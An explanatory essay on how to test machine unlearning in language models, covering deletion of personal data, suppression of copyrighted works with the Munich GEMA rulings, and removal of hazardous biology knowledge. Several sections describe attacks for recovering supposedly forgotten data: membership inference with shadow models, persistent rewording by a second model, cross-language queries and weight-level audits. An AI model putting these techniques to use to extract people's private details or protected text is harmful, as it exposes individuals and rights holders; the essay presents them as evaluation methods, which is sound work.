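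Tests of general usefulness should also compare the unlearned model with the reference. Most papers compare it with the original model and treat any loss as damage. If her books had improved the original model's dialogue, the reference would write slightly worse dialogue than the original, and so should the unlearned model. If the reference can still answer questions about the history of the country where her novels are set, the unlearned model should be able to as well.

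Finally, the developer needs to test for anything the model might have learned from the books beyond their content, using tasks that reuse nothing from them. One test might have each model write new stories in her style and ask readers to judge the resemblance without knowing which model wrote which. The developer has to run these tests on the original model too. If it does no better than the reference, the tests can't detect what it learned from the books, so an unlearned model matching the reference on them wouldn't show that the books' influence is gone.

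## What would show that personal information can no longer be obtained?

Suppose a language model was trained on a post from a patients' forum that contains a woman's name, phone number and diagnosis, and she asks the developer to remove it. She may want the post to stop influencing the model. She may want nobody to be able to tell that the model was trained on it, since that alone would connect her with the forum. Or she may want nobody to be able to get her number or diagnosis out of the model.

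A developer can achieve any one of three goals without the others: removing the influence of a woman's post on a model, keeping her phone number from users, and concealing that the post was in the training data. A model retrained without the post is free of its influence, but may still give out her number if her employer's website also lists it. A model that refuses all questions about her keeps the number from users, but they may infer from the refusals that she asked for deletion, especially if the model readily makes up answers about people who don't exist. If the post resembles thousands of others, an outsider may be unable to tell that it was in the training data even before unlearning, although it influenced the model as much as they did.

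| Claim | Test | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The post no longer influences the model | Distance between the unlearned model and one retrained without the post | The retrained reference |
| Nobody can tell that the post was in the training data | Membership inference | Similar posts that the model never saw |
| Nobody can get the number or diagnosis from the model | Attempts to extract them by several routes | What the same person could guess without the model |

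### What Article 17 asks for

Article 17 of the GDPR requires a company to erase someone's personal data in some cases, such as when the person withdraws consent and the company has no other legal ground for using the data. Exceptions cover legal obligations, the public interest and some research. *Deletion You Can Check* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) points out that the article doesn't define how to test a trained model for personal data that remains.

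It is also unclear whether the article covers trained models. According to Bogen and colleagues, machine learning researchers often assume that it covers both the training examples and the resulting model, but this is still under debate. If it covers the model, the simplest way to comply would be to delete the whole model. Bogen and colleagues consider this an extreme reading, since the developer also trained the model on thousands of other people's data. If the article covers only the training examples, the developer could delete the forum post from the dataset and leave the model unchanged, even if the model still outputs the woman's number.

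CNIL takes an intermediate position, applying GDPR rights to models from which people can extract personal data. Extraction tests therefore help to decide both whether those rights apply and whether the developer has complied.

Bogen and colleagues also discuss a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. It required Google to keep certain links out of the results when people in EU countries search for a person's name, but did not necessarily require it to delete the stored data. This is close to output suppression. For a language model, Bogen and colleagues expect courts to ask whether the developer made a reasonable effort, and to judge this partly by how hard the information is to extract. But if the woman objects that the developer used her post without consent, suppression may not be a relevant remedy.

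### How membership inference works

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual version of this test for unlearning as a game between a tester and an attacker.

1. The tester trains a model and then unlearns some of the records.
2. The tester tosses a coin. On heads, the tester picks one of the forgotten records, and on tails, a record that was never in the training data.
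3. The attacker receives the record, queries the unlearned model and guesses how the coin landed.

An attacker who is right only half the time over many rounds has learned nothing.

The attacker mainly looks at the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the record's text. The loss alone can mislead, because some text is easy for any model to predict. A stronger attacker therefore trains "shadow models", some of which learn and then unlearn the record while others never see it, to find out what loss to expect in each case. Suppose the loss on the woman's post is usually about 2.9 in models that never saw it and about 3.6 in models that learned and then unlearned it. If the released model has a loss of 3.5, the attacker will correctly guess that the developer removed her post.

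In this example, the model predicts her post so badly that it reveals the post was in the training data. A loss of 2.2 would also reveal this, by suggesting that the model still retains the post. The safe value lies in between, at the loss of models that never saw the post. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, use MUSE's privacy leakage score but interpret a positive value as too little forgetting, whereas in MUSE it means too much. Anyone comparing results has to check which interpretation a paper uses.

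The test's result also depends on which unseen records the attacker has to tell apart from the forgotten ones. Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two small language models on text collections, then retrained them without the forget set. The forgotten records should then have been indistinguishable from unseen ones, giving an AUC of about 0.5. The AUC was 0.47 for both models on scientific abstracts, but 0.122 and 0.257 on BookMIA, a collection of books. Values that far from 0.5 would normally indicate a serious leak.

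The books in the forget set came from the same pool as those in the retain set, while the comparison books came from a different one. The retrained models had probably learned patterns common to that whole pool. When Gulati and Wunder used unseen books from the same pool for one of the models, the AUC rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They ran this check only once, after seeing the problem, but the result suggests that a researcher using the original comparison could have judged perfect deletion a failure. The problem also did not show up before fine-tuning, when the AUC was 0.46.

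An AUC near 0.5 can be just as misleading. Gulati and Wunder tested gradient ascent on the abstracts at seven strengths, combining it with ordinary training on the retain set. Four of the strengths gave an average AUC between 0.45 and 0.55, the range Gulati and Wunder had set for a pass. In all four cases, the model's perplexity on the retained records (a measure of how badly it predicts their text) rose to at least 12 times its earlier value. The models passed only because unlearning had damaged them, as with gradient ascent on MUSE.

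### What an average can hide

Suppose an attacker can identify five of 100 forgotten people with certainty and can only guess about the other 95. The AUC is then

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.525,$$

which is still a pass in Gulati and Wunder's range. Opposite errors can hide even more. If five people's records look too familiar and five others' look too strange, the AUC is exactly 0.5, although an attacker who looks for both signs could identify all ten.

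A more informative measure is the share of forgotten records an attacker can identify while wrongly flagging only 1% of unseen ones. Naderloui and colleagues used this measure and concentrated on the most vulnerable records. After unlearning by a form of gradient ascent, their attack identified up to 54% of short text sequences and at least 20% of images in two image collections, compared with 1% for random guessing. The attacker could only query the final model but knew how the developer had trained it and carried out the unlearning.

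Most researchers choose the forget set at random, so it seldom contains data about the people at greatest risk. Wei and colleagues illustrate this with about half a million emails from the energy company Enron. The Houston area code, 713, appears 135,307 times, and the Allentown code, 484, only once. A random forget set with 1% of the emails would have a 99% chance of missing the email that contains the Allentown code. Yet models tend to memorise rare examples more strongly than common ones.

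To test whether rarity itself matters, Wei and colleagues took a random forget set of emails and replaced each area code with the rarest one. They made similar substitutions in two other datasets. In most combinations of six unlearning methods, three kinds of membership inference and two language models, the altered records leaked at least 20% more than the originals. Since nothing else in the emails had changed, this is good evidence that a person with an unusual detail gets less protection than the average suggests.

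### Who asks for deletion, and when

Real deletion requests won't be random. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, compared several patterns of requests. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures, then removed 9,000 of them in batches, retraining from scratch after each batch. With random requests, the final accuracy was 83.2%. When the pictures estimated to contribute most to accuracy were removed first, it was 81.6%. When the requesters updated those estimates after every batch, it fell to 62.7%.

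Cianfarani and Cohen measured accuracy rather than privacy, on one image collection, with requesters who were trying to do as much damage as possible. Accuracy dropped, but the developer retrained the model each time, so faulty unlearning was not the cause. The same unlearning method can therefore look harmless or destructive depending on who requests the deletions. With SCRUB, an approximate method, accuracy usually fell only slightly or not at all.

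They also describe a man who tries out a new model, finds nothing about himself in its answers and doesn't request deletion. The developer then processes other people's deletion requests and publishes the final model, which recites his personal information. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) had already reported a similar effect, in which a record that is safe from membership inference can become vulnerable when the rest of the dataset changes. For this reason, it advises against using membership inference to audit unlearning. At least, a developer who relies on such a test has to repeat it after later deletions, including for people who never requested deletion.

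Unlearning can also reveal who asked for deletion to anyone who has both the old model and the new one. Gulati and Wunder compared models from before and after retraining, and looked for the records on which the loss had changed most. This separated deleted records from retained ones with AUCs above 0.99, even though retraining removes a record's influence completely.

Such an attacker will still make many mistakes if few people ask for deletion. For example, an attacker who flags 97% of 100 deleted records and 1% of 10,000 retained ones will make 97 correct flags and 100 wrong ones. At this ratio of deleted to retained records, Gulati and Wunder estimate that between 37% and 79% of the flags from their two best detectors would be correct. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that, in an image classifier, unlearning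 made many of the retained examples easier to identify as training data.

### Asking in another language

Membership inference starts from a record that the attacker already has. Someone who wants the woman's phone number doesn't have it yet, and can try to get it in many ways, including paraphrases, translations, encoded questions and deliberate attacks. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, call each of these an access path.

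Lizzo and Heck tested one kind in an October 2026 paper, using a multilingual version of TOFU. It has the same questions about invented authors in English, Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, with Hindi and Chinese also in Latin letters. They unlearned 10 percent of the authors in one language, then computed TOFU's forget quality in each of the others, counting a p-value above 0.1 as a pass. The table shows results for Llama 3, which they did not test in Chinese.

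| Language of the questions | Forget quality after unlearning in English | Forget quality after unlearning in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.00165 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.00004 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.0000009 |
| Hindi, native script | 0.0396 | 0.154 |
| Hindi, Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.0896 |

After unlearning in English, the model passed in every language except Hindi in its native script. After unlearning in Hindi, it passed only in native-script Hindi. Poor translation probably doesn't explain the difference, because bilingual reviewers had found 96.5% of a sample of the native-script Hindi translations accurate. Lizzo and Heck also found that the model stores the facts partly in a form shared between languages. Removing the shared part caused forgetting in every language, whereas removing a part specific to one language mostly affected that language.

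Unlearning in English removed most of the difference between the model and the reference in both English and Hindi, although the model still failed the test in Hindi. Before unlearning, the largest gap was about 0.3 in each language. By TOFU's formula for 400 questions, the p-values after unlearning correspond to gaps of about 0.07 in English and 0.10 in Hindi, which fall on opposite sides of the test's threshold. The failures after unlearning in Hindi are stronger evidence, with a gap of 0.19 in Italian.

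A low forget-quality score also doesn't prove that anyone can obtain the facts. It shows only that the relative probabilities the model assigns to prepared answers differ from the reference model's, and damage to the model can cause that too. After unlearning in English, for example, the utility score in native-script Hindi fell from 0.41 to 0.28. Lizzo and Heck's results still show that a pass in one language doesn't establish a pass in another, which is enough for their argument.

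One proposal sets out three levels of evidence for a privacy claim. The lowest, where most papers stop, is forgetting on the benchmark's own questions. The next is forgetting that persists when the wording, language or script changes. The highest is resistance to deliberate attempts to recover the information, such as adversarial prompts or further training. Even a model that passes at every level could still leak the information through a route nobody tested.

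Lizzo and Heck tested only one unlearning method this way. They chose it because it was the only one of seven to pass in English on all three models they compared. They caution that real personal information from pretraining may behave differently from invented facts.

### Trying to recover the facts

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied four unlearning methods to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, using TOFU's smallest forget set. After unlearning, forget quality was between 0.765 and 0.999. A second language model then reworded each question in eight styles and kept revising the attempts that failed. A third model scored how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. Average recovery rates ranged from 72.8% for NPO to 84.3% for RMU, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

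Part of the apparent recovery may be guessing, so these numbers don't establish that unlearning achieved almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues did not run the same attack on a model that had never been trained on information about the authors in the questions. In their main example, the unlearned model gives the birthplace of an author surnamed Al-Kuwaiti as "Kuwait City", which many people would guess from the name. The automatic scoring is also imprecise. When a person checked ten replies, it was wrong on three, and two of those were false answers counted as leaks. All 40 questions concern the same two authors.

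The same paper reports that only 33 of 1,116 replies to plain translated questions, across seven languages, counted as leaks, and none of these were in Hindi, Arabic or Japanese. This seems to conflict with Lizzo and Heck's results, but Gupta and colleagues counted a leak only when a reply shared enough words with the reference answer. If the reference answers were in English, a correct reply in Hindi script would have scored zero. The two papers also used different models, unlearning methods and forget sets.

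*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Hu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison that this experiment lacked. The researchers invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a Canadian postcode and a nine-digit social insurance number. They fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters until the models reproduced every answer exactly, then applied five unlearning methods to the details of a few of these people. An auditor who had full access to the weights and knew the format of the missing details then tried to recover them from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

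In the most striking case, a model treated with a form of gradient ascent answered questions about postcodes with nonsense, which earned it a perfect score for forgetting, but the auditor recovered up to 97% of the postcode information. That figure is probably the share of correct characters, not complete postcodes, because the score counts wrong characters and the forget set contained only five people's postcodes. A model trained to refuse scored 82% for forgetting years of birth when asked directly, but only 3% after the audit. NPO resisted the audit better, though a broader search still got closer to the right answers than random guessing.

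The same audit recovered nothing from a model retrained without the details. The scores stayed the same for postcodes and social insurance numbers, and changed only slightly for blood types and years of birth. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that information remained than a high recovery rate alone would be. But it applies to an attacker who has the weights, and doesn't show what a chatbot's users could obtain.

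Private details are convenient for such tests because most have a single correct value that nobody can work out from other people's. A reader may be able to infer an author's genre from her book titles, but can't infer one person's social insurance number from another's. Hu and colleagues argue that results on general knowledge therefore can't simply carry over to private details. Earlier researchers had recovered forgotten knowledge by storing a model's weights at lower precision, but this alone recovered little of the private information.

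### What invented people can show about real ones

Like TOFU, Hu and colleagues' dataset covers only information a model learned in fine-tuning, from examples the developer can list. A real person's phone number may appear in the pretraining data once or dozens of times, in different formats and next to different facts, and the developer may not find every occurrence.

Other benchmarks don't fill this gap. RWKU covers facts from pretraining, but only about famous people, whose biographies are largely public. Wei and colleagues used real emails, but fine-tuned the models on them. A benchmark of real people's private details would be hard to publish, because publishing it would reveal those details.

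Successful unlearning of invented people's information is weak evidence that a method will work for real people, because the test conditions are unusually favourable. Failure is more informative, though it may exaggerate the problem. Hu and colleagues started from models that had memorised every detail, and a number that appeared only once in pretraining may be much easier to remove. A developer training a new model could get better evidence by adding invented records to the pretraining data, varying their wording and number of copies, and later unlearning some of them.

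### Naming the adversary

Nobody can test the claim that the woman's number is impossible for anyone to obtain, so the developer has to specify which kinds of adversary should be unable to obtain it. Each kind requires a different test.

| Adversary | What they have | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| A user of the chatbot | The model's replies | Direct questions, paraphrases, other languages and persistent rewording |
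| Someone who downloads the model | The weights | All of the above, the probabilities behind the replies, and further training |
| Someone who kept an older version | Both models | Whether the differences between them reveal who asked for deletion |
| Someone who knows her | Part of the information, such as her area code | Whether the model supplies the rest |

Even a user who sees only text may be able to tell that someone asked for deletion. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tests for this by scoring how abnormal each reply looks, counting refusals as one sign. It compares replies about forgotten authors with replies to the same questions about authors who were never in the data.

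Evaluators should report how many people each adversary exposed. *Data-Free Privacy-Preserving for LLMs via Model Inversion and Selective Unlearning* (2026) counts a sample as exposed if any of its sensitive details appears in any of the model's attempts. This rule is suitable because attackers can ask repeatedly. If each reply has a 2% chance of containing the woman's number, 100 independent replies have an 87% chance of revealing it at least once.

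An attack that exposes nobody's information is stronger evidence when more people are tested. If it exposes none of five randomly chosen people, the true share of exposed people could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If it exposes none of 300, the upper limit is about 1%. The developer should test people with rare details separately, because there may be too few of them to affect the overall rate.

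Finally, the developer needs to know how often the same attacks would succeed by guessing. A random guess at one of the eight blood types will be right one time in eight, but a correct nine-digit number is almost certainly a leak. If a retrained reference gives the woman's number as often as the unlearned model, the developer may have deleted her post successfully. She can still reasonably object, and the developer would then have to find the other sources of the number or block it in the model's replies.

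## What would show that a protected work is no longer reproduced?

Suppose a chatbot has printed two pages of the novelist's best-known book, and her publisher writes to the developer. The publisher may want the chatbot to stop printing her text word for word, and perhaps also to stop printing text so close to hers that a court would call it a copy. The publisher may also object that the model's weights contain the book, or that the developer used the book for training at all.

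These are four different claims, and a developer can meet one without meeting the others. A filter that blocks the book's exact sentences may let through a version with a few words changed, and it does not change the model's weights. If the developer copied the book to train a model, no later change to the model undoes that. The developer's record of its training data is the evidence about past use.

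### Copyright does not cover the plot

Bogen and colleagues explain that US copyright law protects an author's expression, such as a particular paragraph, but not the facts or ideas in it. So a model that names the person the novelist's heroine marries has not normally copied the novelist's expression.

A quiz on the plot is therefore poor evidence for any of the four claims. A model that fails it may still recite the first chapter when given the opening line, or write a close imitation of it. Its weights may also contain text that it doesn't use when answering questions. A model that never trained on the book may pass because it trained on reviews. Yet a model that shows less knowledge of a book gets a better result on both the familiarity scores in *Who's Harry Potter?* and the question-answering score in MUSE.

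### No formula for similarity

To decide whether something infringes copyright, US courts ask whether it is "substantially similar" to the original in its expression. Bogen and colleagues point out that the common tests for this are subjective and that no simple formula applies across works and genres. Copying a colour scheme may matter for one picture and not for another. Two works can also resemble each other in a general way without infringement.

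Even a close copy may be lawful if it parodies the original or comments on it. Whether it is lawful depends partly on what someone does with the text and how it affects the market for the original, and a program can't determine either from the text alone. A word-overlap score can identify passages for a person to examine, but no threshold on it is equivalent to the legal test.

Even after a work is removed from the training data, a model's outputs may still resemble it, because quotations, adaptations and unauthorised copies may remain. CommonCanvas, for example, learned to draw Mickey Mouse from people's own photographs. Bogen and colleagues consider how a company might use this in court, where independent creation is a defence to copyright infringement. The company could retrain its model without the novelist's book, show that the new model still writes similar passages, and argue that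 her book was not the cause. But those passages may come from other people's texts that derive from her book, so the experiment doesn't show that the model produced them independently.

If the retrained model writes nothing similar, that is better evidence that her book was the cause. But a single retrained model isn't conclusive, because two models trained on identical data can give different outputs.

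### From a title to a forget set

The publisher's letter names a book, but an unlearning method needs specific pieces of text to train on. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) calls finding those pieces "forget set curation". TOFU and MUSE don't need this step because their makers taught the models the material themselves and know exactly what they used. A developer with a real request has to search a training set of perhaps trillions of tokens. Xu and colleagues warn that a forget set that is convenient to assemble can leave out records that contributed.

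Song lyrics can spread widely. Jha and colleagues searched one training collection for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matching text in at least 147 documents. Across the collections and websites they examined, lines from the song appeared in a Python file, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Part of a song can also be in the data before the song is released. About 20% of the words in "Red Terror" by The Weeknd appear, in matching runs of seven or more words, in a collection that predates the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

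These searches find only exact matches, and a match doesn't prove that the model learned the line from that document. Jha and colleagues also cite research in which models completed passages word for word even after researchers had removed the exact matches from the training data.

### What CleanSlate measures

Jha and colleagues built the CleanSlate benchmark to test this step. It has 4,616 songs from the US Billboard charts of 1970 to 2025 and 50 books, most of them from the free library Project Gutenberg. The goal is output suppression. A model should stop reproducing the requested works, reproduce others as before, and retain information about what all of them are about.

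The test slides a window along each work, ten characters at a time. The model gets 100 characters, $x$, and the test calculates how probable it finds the next 100, $z$:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=1}^{|z|} p(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}),$$

where $z_t$ is the $t$-th token of the continuation and $z_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. A window counts as extractable if $p_z$ is at least 0.001. For a continuation of 25 tokens, that takes an average probability of about 0.76 per token. Someone who sampled such a continuation 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of getting the exact text at least once.

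A work counts as extractable from a model if at least 5% of its windows are extractable. Jha and colleagues profiled each of six models separately, ranging from 7 to 32 billion parameters, because different models reproduce different passages. They requested suppression of 50 extractable works per model, except for OLMo-3-7B, for which only 38 works in the collection qualified. So if a developer reports that OLMo-3-7B doesn't reproduce a song, that probably shows nothing about unlearning unless the model reproduced the song beforehand.

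A model can assign high probability to text from a work it has not memorised. The training data of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-32B predates The Weeknd's song "Drive", yet both models assign high probability to parts of its chorus. The chorus repeats itself, so the first 100 characters make the next 100 largely predictable.

Jha and colleagues compared four ways of choosing the forget set. Two use keyword search, one in a sample of pretraining text and the other in a collection for a later training stage. A third looks for exact matches in that later collection. The fourth takes every window of the requested works, the same windows the test uses, and is meant to check the evaluation, not to serve as a practical method.

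They then ran three unlearning methods, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a copy of itself with the score of each correct next token lowered. The table gives averages over three of the models. In each cell, the first number is the percentage fall in extractable windows for the requested works, and the second is the fall for all the other works. Ideally, the first would be 100 and the second 0.

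| Source of the forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining text | 10.5 / 18.7 | 98.2 / 83.5 | 32.8 / 35.5 |
| Keyword search, later training text | 6.8 / 20.1 | 92.9 / 86.5 | 37.4 / 48.2 |
| Exact-match search, later training text | 7.9 / 20.6 | 84.5 / 79.0 | 34.8 / 44.3 |
| The requested works themselves | 100.0 / 84.9 | 100.0 / 84.1 | 67.5 / 66.1 |

The sets found by searching barely worked with SimNPO, but UNDIAL suppressed most of the requested text using the same sets. The searches had therefore found something useful. Testing only one of these methods could have led to the wrong conclusion about the searches.

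No combination was selective, because whenever a method suppressed most of the requested text, it also suppressed most of the text that nobody had asked to remove. After SimNPO training to unlearn the requested works, Llama lost practically all of its 11,130 extractable windows in other works. This suggests that the method stopped the model from reciting in general, which is poor evidence that it removed 50 particular works. A model retrained without those 50 would presumably still recite many of the others.

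The training setup may explain some of this. Jha and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text to preserve other abilities, but that text did little to reinforce the models' ability to recite songs or novels. A retain set with other lyrics might have preserved that ability better. The forget sets also differed in size, ranging from 2,901 to 8,513 windows for Llama, and larger sets meant more training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of text.

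Damage to general abilities varied more. When the forget set was the works themselves, UNDIAL left the average over six general tests almost unchanged, while SimNPO lowered it by 5.1 percentage points. The worst cases came from RMU. When the forget set came from pretraining text, RMU removed 97% of Llama's extractable windows in the requested works, but Llama's score on school mathematics fell from 50.6% to about 2%, so the model had not forgotten the works in any useful sense.

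CleanSlate also has a quiz of 12,088 questions about the content of the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. The quiz is a poor measure of copying. After UNDIAL training on the requested works, OLMo-3-7B had no extractable windows left in them, but its quiz score had risen by 0.2 points. After SimNPO training on one of the keyword-search sets, Qwen3-8B's quiz score had fallen by 5.8 points from 34.7%, but the model had lost only 2.3% of the extractable windows. The quiz scores cover requested and other works together, so the change for the requested works alone could be larger.

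### When the weights count as a copy

In November 2025, a Munich court ruled on whether a language model contains the texts it can recite. GEMA, a German society that manages songwriters' rights, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. With web search turned off, GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a given song were. The lyrics it gave were recognisable, though not always exact. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), mostly favoured GEMA.

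OpenAI objected that the lawyers had provoked the replies, partly by setting up some of the chatbots as experts on lyrics. To show that a user can make a model say anything, it submitted a puzzle of 13 questions whose answers, in order, formed a few lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example helped GEMA, because GEMA's own questions had been far simpler. Nobody disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, and the court considered them too long and complex for the replies to match them by chance.

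The court then held that the memorised lyrics were legally a copy, wherever in the weights they were. It compared them to an MP3 file, which stores music in compressed form, and to a type of JPEG image whose information is scattered through the file. GEMA did not have to point to a distinct record in the model. The court added that a copy exists even if extracting the text takes special knowledge, such as full access to the weights. It issued one order against copies in the model and another against copies in the output.

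The judgment covers only the nine lyrics, as Meese (2025) notes in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. It is not final, and OpenAI has appealed. The company says its models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies that anyone could simply retrieve, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). The appeal was still pending in August 2026, when Simmons & Simmons published *GEMA v Suno AI*.

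That article concerns a second case, which the same court decided on July 31, 2026, against the music generator Suno. LG München I (2026) made separate orders about copying songs for training, storing them in the model, offering the model to the public, and producing altered versions of the songs. According to the law firm Bristows, the court found that Suno's models had memorised the songs because the models largely rebuilt them from short, open-ended prompts. The Decoder doubts that the prompts were short and open-ended, since GEMA's staff had entered the complete lyrics. But the staff had not entered any melody, so the prompts alone can't account for a matching tune. They entered the same prompt 176 times for one song and four times for another. Such counts matter for estimating how often an ordinary user would get a copy.

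Courts elsewhere may disagree. Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich* describes a UK ruling that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy, because its weights don't store the works.

If the Munich view prevails, a model that recites a song in an output test will count as containing it, but output tests won't be able to show that a song is gone. Someone with the weights may still be able to recover text that the model no longer recites. Tests with full access to the weights would be more relevant, including tests that train the model further and do the same to a model that never saw the work, for comparison. Even these could miss a copy that another technique would find. OpenAI told the court that, in the current state of research, nobody can make a model unlearn a particular piece of content.

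### When a filter is enough

An output filter may still be the best answer if the publisher objects only to the chatbot printing her text. The developer can compare each reply with the book and block any long match. This leaves the model's other abilities intact, unlike most of the methods in CleanSlate. The developer also doesn't have to find every document that quotes the book, because the filter needs only the book itself. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that suppression may satisfy some legal requirements, and that courts might accept tests of how well it works.

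The Munich court held OpenAI responsible for what ChatGPT produced in reply to simple prompts, but said that responsibility can pass to a user who provokes a copy. A filter that reliably blocks copies in reply to ordinary requests might therefore prevent most of the outputs for which a company is liable. For the copy in the weights, however, the court thought it didn't matter how hard the text was to obtain.

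The argument only works while the developer keeps the weights private. An exact-match filter will also miss altered versions, and a looser one will block more lawful quotation and parody. Developers should therefore test the complete service and report how many copies it lets through and how many legitimate replies it blocks.

### How to test for copies

The developer should first measure how much of the book the original model reproduces. A novel of 500,000 characters has about 50,000 windows of the kind CleanSlate uses. If 50 remain extractable after unlearning, that is only 0.1%, but they may all come from one passage of about 700 characters, perhaps the most famous in the book, so the developer should also report where they are.

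The developer should also report the probability of extracting each window of text, not just the number of windows above a threshold. CleanSlate no longer counts a window as extractable when its probability is 0.0009, but a million requests for it would still produce about 900 exact copies. To account for text that is predictable without training on the book, the developer can run the same test on a model that was not trained on it, or on comparable passages written after training.

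Some prompts should differ from those used for unlearning, including longer and shorter openings of the work and plain requests by title, as in the GEMA case. If the claim is about the weights, testers need access to the weights without any filter.

An exact-match search can miss a passage with a single changed word, so near-copies need a separate test. The developer can collect many replies from the model, search them for long shared phrases and passages with small changes, and have people compare the closest matches with the book. Readers who know copyright law can say which matches look like infringement, though only a court can settle that. The results should include the number of attempts and all the close matches, not just a few examples.

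A benchmark should score questions about the plot and characters separately from extraction, and the model's score on them should not change after unlearning. Combining the two scores would reward a developer for making the model ignorant of a book it is free to discuss.

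## What would show that a model has lost hazardous knowledge?

A developer about to publish a model's weights may want the model to be of little use to anyone planning a biological attack. Success then depends on what someone could do with the model that they couldn't do without it, not on whether a particular book, person or document has been removed.

### Someone has to draw the boundary

Few texts are dangerous on their own. Bogen and colleagues point out that people can often derive dangerous knowledge from harmless material. Someone could work out the formulas of toxic molecules from an ordinary high school chemistry course, but removing all high school chemistry from a model would go too far. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a developer who wants to prevent help with weapons should block only step-by-step instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry. That question can't be settled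 from the training data, so this goal has no natural forget set, and someone has to write a policy on what to remove.

WMDP comes with sample documents for unlearning, but they don't cover all of its questions. *SHRED* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method, found keywords from the correct answers in those documents for 92.9% of the biology questions but only about 46% of the cybersecurity questions. A method that suppresses only what it finds in the documents will miss much of what the benchmark tests in cybersecurity.

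Drawing the boundary too broadly also catches unrelated material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from ever learning the biology that WMDP covers. They used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from WMDP's biology documents, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of them. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the documents on the target subject, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else. The terms included "bioinformatics" and "hematopoiesis", the formation of blood cells. O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP as their target and did not try to define what a model should be allowed to know.

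### From a score to a risk

Anyone who concludes from a low WMDP score that a model is safer makes three inferences, and each needs its own evidence.

| Inference | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model scores low, so it lacks the knowledge | Questions without shortcuts, answers in the model's own words, and tests on the weights if users will have them |
| It lacks the knowledge, so it gives little usable help | Realistic tasks, including some where the user supplies documents |
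| It gives little help, so the risk is lower | A comparison with what the same people can do without the model, and a judgement about who they are |

Papers often assume without argument that WMDP accuracy shows whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), for example, says this accuracy reflects whether a model has "truly forgotten" the sensitive knowledge.

However, a model can answer many of the questions without that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. They also gave three language models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. All three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected if they had been guessing independently.

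O'Brien and colleagues removed those 405 questions, which left 868. They also made a version without answer options, in which the model assigns a probability to each possible answer without seeing the others. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72% on the full set, 65% on the 868 questions and 46% on the version without options. A large part of its original score may therefore reflect skill at multiple-choice tests.

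Some questions also cover knowledge that nobody needs to remove. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that human raters checked 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them harmless, including one about how to compress files. The model under test started at 58%. If it kept that accuracy on the 20 harmless questions and guessed on the rest, it would score

$$\frac{108 \times 0.25 + 20 \times 0.58}{128} \approx 0.30.$$

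If it got all 20 right, it would score 37%. A method that reaches 25% may thus have removed more than it should.

Combining the subjects into one score hides still more detail. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) combines the biology and cybersecurity scores by taking the square root of their mean square. A model with 25% on biology and 45% on cybersecurity gets about 36%, the same as a model with 36% on both. A safety reviewer needs to know that the first model may have lost the biology knowledge and kept most of the cybersecurity knowledge.

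### Models that never learned the subject

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One model trained on unfiltered data. For another, a strict filter removed every document flagged by the term list, or 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training. A third had a looser filter in the final stage, where a classifier checked the flagged documents and put back those it judged harmless. The table shows percent accuracy on WMDP's biology questions.

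| Training data | All questions | The 405 questions with shortcuts | The other 868 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strict filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Looser filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

The filtered models are close to a retrained reference for this goal. They have the same design as the unfiltered model and were trained on the same number of tokens, but without most of the text on the subject. They differ from a true retrained reference in that the text to leave out was selected by a filter rather than a deletion request.

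They also suggest that a model that lacks knowledge of the subject but is otherwise undamaged should score about 40% on the full set of questions, not 25%. RMU lowered Zephyr's score to about 30%, even though Zephyr started well above the unfiltered model here. The comparison is rough because Zephyr is a different model. But if a model scores lower than one that never learned the subject, unlearning has probably also disrupted its ability to answer such questions, and some of the knowledge may remain.

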